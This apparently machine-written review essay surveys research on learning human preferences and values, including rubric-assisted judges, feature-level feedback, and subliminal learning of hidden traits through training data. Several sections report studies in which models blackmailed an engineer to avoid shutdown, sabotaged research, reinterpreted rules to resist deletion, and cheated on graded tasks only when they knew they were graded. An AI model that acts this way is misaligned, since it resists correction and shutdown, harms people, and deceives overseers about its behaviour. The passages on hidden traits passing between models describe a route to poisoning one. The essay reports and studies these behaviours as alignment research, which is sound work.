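A rubric counts as helpful if it leads the model to the right answer with a larger margin than it had without a rubric. It counts as misleading if it leads the model to the wrong answer with a lower margin than before. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, for a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.7 (a margin of 0.85) is helpful, and one that lowers it to 0.4 (a margin of −0.41) is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, because the model still chooses correctly but with a smaller margin.

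The most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair then serve as training data for two models. One learns to write rubrics, and the other learns to judge both the answers and the rubric. If the second model classifies a rubric as misleading, it judges the pair again without one. This raised average accuracy to 58.3% for Tulu and 78.5% for Qwen. Discarding misleading rubrics helped most when they were common. As their share in one test rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the C2 judge's fell only from 76% to 70%.

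The weaker model, Tulu, benefited far more from rubrics written by another model. Its average rose from 55.0% to 70.4% with rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B. However, the model that writes a rubric sees both answers first, so a strong model can decide which is better and write criteria that favour it. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the larger model's judgment of the answers rather than from better criteria.

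### Asking people which features mattered

All these methods rely on a language model to work out people's reasons. A system can also ask people for their reasons along with their choices. Analysing reasons first seemed to make the jam tasters' judgements worse, but reasons could clear up what a choice leaves ambiguous. For example, someone who picks a green, light mushroom over a brown, heavy one may care about colour, weight or both.

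*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this with invented mushrooms that had six features, such as colour, smell and weight. For each pair, people chose the better mushroom, said which had the better value on each feature, and described the features that mattered. The learner assumed any feature left out of the description was irrelevant to that choice. If someone mentioned only colour, swapping the two mushrooms' weights should not change the choice, so the swapped pair could serve as another training example. When the mushrooms differ on five features the person leaves out, one answer yields up to 31 extra pairs (2⁵ − 1).

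In simulations, the learner needed fewer pairs with this information than with choices alone. The information helped most when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, gave similar results, but Peng and colleagues report the gains only as learning curves, not as a single number. Participants who gave descriptions did not take significantly longer than those who only chose, though a real difference could easily go undetected in groups of 12.

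The participants applied scoring formulas the researchers had given them, so every standard was easy to state. Real people may name the wrong features, as they did with urgency in the study by Lai and colleagues. Such a mistake would give the mushroom learner up to 31 wrong examples at once. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having any preference about bounciness, colour or size. Asking about features would not help explain that choice.

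### Checking what the system inferred

Correcting a reason is usually easier than thinking of one. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) therefore have the system suggest reasons for people to check. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten dimensions. The dimensions for films include emotional depth and humour, and those for moral dilemmas include privacy and respect for tradition. The method then links each dimension to a direction in the space of 4,096 numbers used to represent an option. A person's choices determine how much weight each dimension gets.

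The researchers tested the method with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. Everyone made 20 choices, and one group did nothing else. After each choice, the other two groups saw three inferences about their preferences. One of these groups confirmed or removed each inference, and the other could correct the inference's strength on a five-point scale, from "skip" to "love" for films. The table shows how much this feedback changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using only the same people's choices and the ten dimensions.

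| Feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Correct the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The film result for confirming or removing inferences was not significant, but the other three results were. Feedback helped most when people had made only a few choices, which revealed little on their own, and it helped less as they made more.

The ten dimensions also improved predictions for the group that only made choices and gave no feedback. These predictions were 8.1 points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on films than predictions from ten random directions. Random directions are a weak comparison, though. Ten directions that a standard statistical method found without using words did about as well as the ten dimensions on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. Most of the gain on films therefore seems to come from reducing thousands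 of numbers to a well-chosen few, not from describing them in words.

People liked the summaries of their preferences better when these took their feedback into account, even in the film group whose feedback hadn't improved accuracy. So their approval of a summary is poor evidence that it predicts what they will choose. The summaries gained more approval for films than for moral dilemmas, and Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest from this that people find it easier to put their taste in films into words than their moral preferences. But confirming or removing inferences improved accuracy only for moral dilemmas.

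### Talking through a standard

A longer conversation may help people whose standard is still unclear to them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, which shows a person varied examples of behaviour and asks for comments. A language model then suggests which features the person seems to be using and which others they might consider, and the person responds. Next, the system asks about the example it is least sure how to judge. A language model, GPT-3.5 in these tests, then judges new cases with the whole conversation in its prompt.

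In the first study, 21 people judged whether a figure collecting apples on a grid was behaving respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option harmed someone. The baseline also used people's written explanations of the same kinds of examples, but without the dialogue. For each person, the researchers also trained a small neural network on 30 of that person's labels, without explanations.

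| What the system learned from | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Explained examples | 59% | 53% |
| Explained examples and dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| 30 unexplained labels | 59% | 79% |

The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 and 12 points, which shows the value of adding reflection to explanations, not the value of the explanations themselves. In the first study, a conversation about four examples also did better than 30 unexplained labels, but in the second, unexplained labels did much better than a conversation about six examples. The network in the second study received each dilemma as 26 relevant numbers, so it did not have to identify what was in the scene. A network that had to read pictures of the same dilemmas reached 67% accuracy, about the same as the dialogue.

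Using fewer examples did not reduce the work. In the first study, the dialogue took 16 minutes on average, while labelling 50 cases took under 14. At that rate, labelling 30 cases would take about eight minutes, half as long as the dialogue. In the second study, labelling 30 cases would take about seven minutes, while the dialogue took more than 18.

The dialogue was most useful where people had different standards. Participants in the first study used 12 features between them to judge respect, and only two people used the same set. One person considered only whether the figure stayed in its own part of the grid, while others used seven features. A network trained on everyone's labels together did no better than chance in that study, but reached 77% on the car dilemmas, where people agreed more.

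Some participants changed their definition of respect when the system suggested features they had not considered. They labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so part of the dialogue's advantage may come from changing their standard, not only from recording it. Blair and colleagues regard this reflection as a benefit, because people often form preferences about unfamiliar situations while thinking about them. But a system that suggests features to consider can also steer people towards them. Reflection didn't give everyone a reason for every choice. One participant in the car study relied on "first instinct" or "vibes" for several difficult cases.

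### Words that need clarifying

Even when someone can name a criterion, the name may not be specific enough for a system to apply. An essay can be original in its ideas, its style or its structure, so a judge told to reward "originality" has to pick one. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls such a description soft, and defines softness as the diversity of reasonable interpretations a description allows. In a preliminary study, people largely agreed on which descriptions were softer, and their rankings matched how varied their interpretations were. Clarifying a description changed how soft they considered it.

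Their system, AttriFy, estimates how soft a description is and asks questions when it seems too soft to use. It bases the questions on the user's collection of texts, then turns the clarified description into a short program that gives each text a value. The user can inspect the values and revise the definition. This could help the magazine editor's assistant, who knows that the editor wants "a confident opening" but not which openings count. The editor may not know either until they see the program give a high value to an opening that is loud but not confident.

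AttriFy clarifies what a quality means but not how much someone wants it. Holter and colleagues compared it with an ordinary language model in an exploratory study with 32 people. The study did not cover learning people's preferences, so it doesn't estimate how much such clarification would improve predictions of their choices.

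## Teaching values that must hold in new situations

Most of the tests so far gave the learner new items of a familiar kind, such as another pair of stories or another film. But an assistant who learned an editor's taste from short stories may have to judge a play, and a model that learned to behave well in conversation may have to manage a company's email. Generalisation is how well a learner applies what it learned to situations unlike its examples. A learner can reproduce every example and still generalise badly, because the examples also fit other standards, which may lead to different judgments only when the situation changes.

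### Stating a preference before acting on it

Someone who tells a household robot to "prepare an apple" doesn't say whether to wash it, cut it or put it on the table. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can fill such gaps from a user's earlier behaviour, and they have since updated the study with newer models. A model sees three recordings of a simulated user, then gets a vague instruction in a new scene. In one case, the user carries fruits to a bed but puts a DVD on a table, and the new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. The user's preference is "put fruit on the bed", but Llama 3, an older model, put the pencil there too.

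The researchers had models plan in several ways. In their proposed method, the model first states the preference as a language hypothesis, and a second prompt asks for a plan based on that statement, without the recordings. The table shows how many steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the plan from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watched the recordings as video, into the correct one. Option-level preferences concern where things go and how to handle them, and their correct plans averaged about 16 steps. Sequence-level preferences concern the order of tasks, and their correct plans averaged about 36.

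| What the model planned from | Option-level errors | Sequence-level errors |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings | 8.7 | 24.5 |
| The recordings, with an instruction to infer the preference silently | 4.6 | 15.7 |
| Its own statement of the preference | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| A statement of the true preference | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Stating the preference first roughly halved the errors. Inferring it without writing it down achieved 94% of that gain for option-level preferences and about three-quarters for sequence-level ones. Most of the benefit came from looking for a preference, and writing it down helped mainly with the order of tasks.

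Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of words to compression. A recording includes details such as lighting, furniture and camera angle, while "wash fruit before cutting" keeps only what matters in another kitchen. In this case, the details lost in the summary were mostly a distraction. When Gemini planned directly from recordings of this preference, it often left out the brief washing step.

The study doesn't directly test whether stated preferences carry over to new scenes better than imitation does. All the planning took place in new scenes, so there are no results from familiar ones for comparison. The researchers did compare how accurately models named the preference in familiar and new rooms. For sequence-level preferences, Gemini's accuracy fell from 68% in familiar rooms to 52% in new ones. GPT-5.5, which read a text log of the user's actions, fell from 87% to 78%. Both models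 were putting the preference into words, so the difference between them can't show that words work better than imitation.

The method's weak point is naming the right preference. In new rooms, Gemini correctly named only 63% of option-level preferences and 52% of sequence-level ones. The planner doesn't receive the recordings, so it can't correct a wrongly stated preference. GPT-5.5 named 92% and 78% correctly from text logs, so much of Gemini's difficulty probably came from interpreting video.

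The task was also easier than describing a preference from scratch, because the prompt listed the possible preferences and asked the model to choose one. Every preference was therefore one that somebody had already put into words. The prompt for planning directly from recordings did not include this list, which may explain part of the gain. Even without recordings, GPT-5.5 chose the right option-level preference 82% of the time, apparently by common sense. It was right only 19% of the time for sequence-level preferences, so they are the better test of learning from behaviour.

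### Good behaviour with and without good reasons

A company wants its assistant's values to hold in situations that nobody foresaw. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. For example, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem in Claude 4 mainly to its harmlessness training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting it fell back on what it had learned before safety training, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

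The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of transcripts and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good behaviour and fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
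| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The second and third rows are the closest comparison. Every transcript in both sets shows the assistant resisting temptation. To get fuller reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the prompt and removed them before training. These included instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. The results were similar when all the sets had the same number of transcripts.

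In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one transcript, a security specialist for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold and explains why people who know the grid should decide. Such conversations look much less like the tests, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the tests.

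In a broader automated audit, training on dilemmas like those in the tests hardly improved the results, while the model trained on advice had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour. A company that trains on its own test may therefore mostly lose the ability to detect the problem. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best.

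This is good evidence for training on well-reasoned examples, but it compares less ethical reasoning with more, not examples with words. The explained transcripts are demonstrations too, and the "plain" ones contain some reasoning. In a published sample, an assistant that inspects ships refuses to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity.

Reasons alone also don't explain why some training carried over to the audit and some didn't. The 85-million-token set appears to consist of dilemmas with the fuller reasoning, yet the model trained on it also did poorly on the audit. The advice may have worked better because it covered more varied situations or because the answers were better. Claude had rewritten each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution to refer to, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved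 both the advice and the reasons for it.

None of the sets tested a standard that is hard to put into words, since Anthropic had already written its constitution and a model could check every answer against it. The study also didn't compare ranked examples with explanations. When the researchers used a reward model's scores to select transcripts of similar dilemmas, the result was even worse than the 15% they got by checking for good behaviour. They believe the reward model was bad at scoring such situations. A standard learned from comparisons can therefore fail in the same unfamiliar setting as the assistant it is supposed to correct.

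### Learning about values from documents

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss it, and through stories about AIs that behave well. Claude wrote these documents, none of which show an assistant talking to a user. Training on a large collection of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

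Documents taught the constitution's content better than the same information written as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, while a conversation may only teach it how the assistant talks. The stories have the further advantage that a narrator can describe why a character acts as it does. But the researchers don't know whether describing these reasons is essential or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would be enough.

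A related experiment shows more clearly what an explanation adds, because it keeps the examples the same. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes how a team led by Chloe Li in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained two copies of a model on identical preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. The team had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. The first copy then favoured pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

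The cheeses fit both explanations, much as the numbers up to 1000 fit both the teacher's and the pupil's understanding of "add 2". The explanation determined how the model continued, and a wrong explanation would presumably have done the same. Many of the people choosing posters or writing assistance seem to have misreported their reasons, and a wrong reason attached to good examples could mislead a learner more than the examples alone.

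Li's team also tested scenarios in which a model learns that it will be shut down. Training one model, Qwen3-32B, on explanatory documents before examples reduced its misbehaviour from 54% to 7%. Rules with explanations generalised better than rules alone. Models sometimes reinterpreted unexplained rules to justify harm. For instance, a model might treat its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. The team did not test whether the benefits persist after reinforcement learning.

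Anthropic gives similar reasons for explaining itself in *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. The company's earlier constitution, like the principles in Constitutional AI, was a list of separate rules. Anthropic now argues that to exercise good judgement in new situations, a model needs to understand why it should behave in certain ways. It hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself, and to find the best action in cases the rules don't cover. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement instead of a checklist.

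The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, and Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make behaviour more predictable. The comparison with professionals also shows that the approach depends heavily on what the reader already knows. Senior professionals can work from broad principles because they have long experience, much of which they couldn't write down.

### Behaviour that spreads without an explanation

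Good behaviour can also generalise without giving the model a document about values. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. This was only a small part of the model's training, but the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved results on detecting deception, and training without any health or science conversations improved results on health.

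The OpenAI researchers had names for the traits they wanted, so these were also standards that people could state. But the result is evidence against the idea that a model must read an explanation to generalise well. Nobody has directly compared OpenAI's method with Anthropic's.

It is hard to predict how broadly a model will apply what it learns in training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two lines of research. In one, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to recommend theft and praise Hitler. A model trained to use 19th-century names for birds began to express 19th-century views about women. In the other, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat on graded tasks but still refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, unless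 the prompt and setting made clear that it was being graded.

Models learned something broader than intended from the bird names, but something narrower than the researchers might have feared from the cheating. In both cases, the examples didn't show which situations the models should treat alike. Explanations can help with this, but they haven't made generalisation reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment came from Anthropic, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell from their words what they have learned.

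### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unexplained examples can also teach things that no reader can find in them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it in its prompt that it loves cats.
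2. The teacher does something unrelated, such as continuing sequences of random numbers.
3. The researchers train a "student" model on the teacher's answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The effect remains even when the researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. Both harmless preferences and harmful tendencies can pass to the student.

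The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) notes that a preference for owls does not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. However, Hu and colleagues mention later work that found some transfer between different models when the teacher's answers covered a wide range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Hiding these positions from the student during training mostly removes the effect.

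Even abilities with no natural description can pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls*, researchers trained a teacher to reproduce the outputs of a small random neural network with 420 parameters. They then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, and the student acquired some of this ability. But transfer can be imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which includes tests with 30 favourite colours, similar traits tended to strengthen together, and sometimes a student gained more of a related trait than of the teacher's own.

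A student's training may not carry over to even a slightly different situation. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those. With the best setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals, up from 9% before training. The rate fell to 20% when the prompt called the student ChatGPT instead of Qwen, and to 13% when there was no system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

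Calling the effect an artifact may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for customers. Hu and colleagues also produced it without LoRA, by training only the weights that represent individual tokens. This worked even in models that had shown no sign of the effect under the usual method.

Hu and colleagues also showed that a trait can be easy to put into words even when nobody can see it in the examples. On average, the prompt that produced the teacher's answers predicts them better than any other prompt does. Their method, SALVE, therefore searches for the text that best predicts the data:

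1. It adjusts a set of numbers that stand in for a prompt until the model predicts the teacher's answers as well as possible.
2. It asks the same model to write out this numerical prompt in ordinary language.
3. It builds the description sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the answers.

In 18 of 20 attempts, the resulting text named the right animal. One text described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini never named the animal in 20 attempts when it instead read samples of the numbers and suggested prompts. For the cat data, it described a strict solver of number puzzles. The numbers conveyed the trait only to a model that shared the teacher's weights, but that model could produce a readable description of it. ARGO exposed biases in reward models through a similar search for text that reproduces their judgements.

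Ranked examples can also carry hidden traits. Hu and colleagues describe a technique that selects real preference pairs by how well they agree with a chosen prompt. The selected pairs can teach a trait that none of them mentions, and SALVE reliably recovered the prompt from them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that an LLM judge's hidden trait can reach a student through scores alone. They trained the student only on its own outputs, each of which the judge had scored once. They detected no transfer when the judge was based on a different model or had acquired the same preference from different data.

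These conditions matter when people hope to convey through unexplained examples what they can't say. An editor and an AI assistant don't share a base model, so subliminal learning gives little reason to expect the editor's taste to reach the assistant through a hidden channel, and the assistant still has to detect that taste in the stories.

Explained examples can also carry hidden influence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote answers under special instructions, and the researchers removed the instructions before training Claude Sonnet 4 on the answers. The teacher and student were the same underlying model, as in a typical subliminal learning experiment. Some of the improvement that Kutasov and colleagues attribute to visible reasoning could therefore have come from features of the text that no reader would notice. Training a model from a different family on the same transcripts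 would help separate the two effects, because the visible reasons would remain while most of the hidden influence should disappear.
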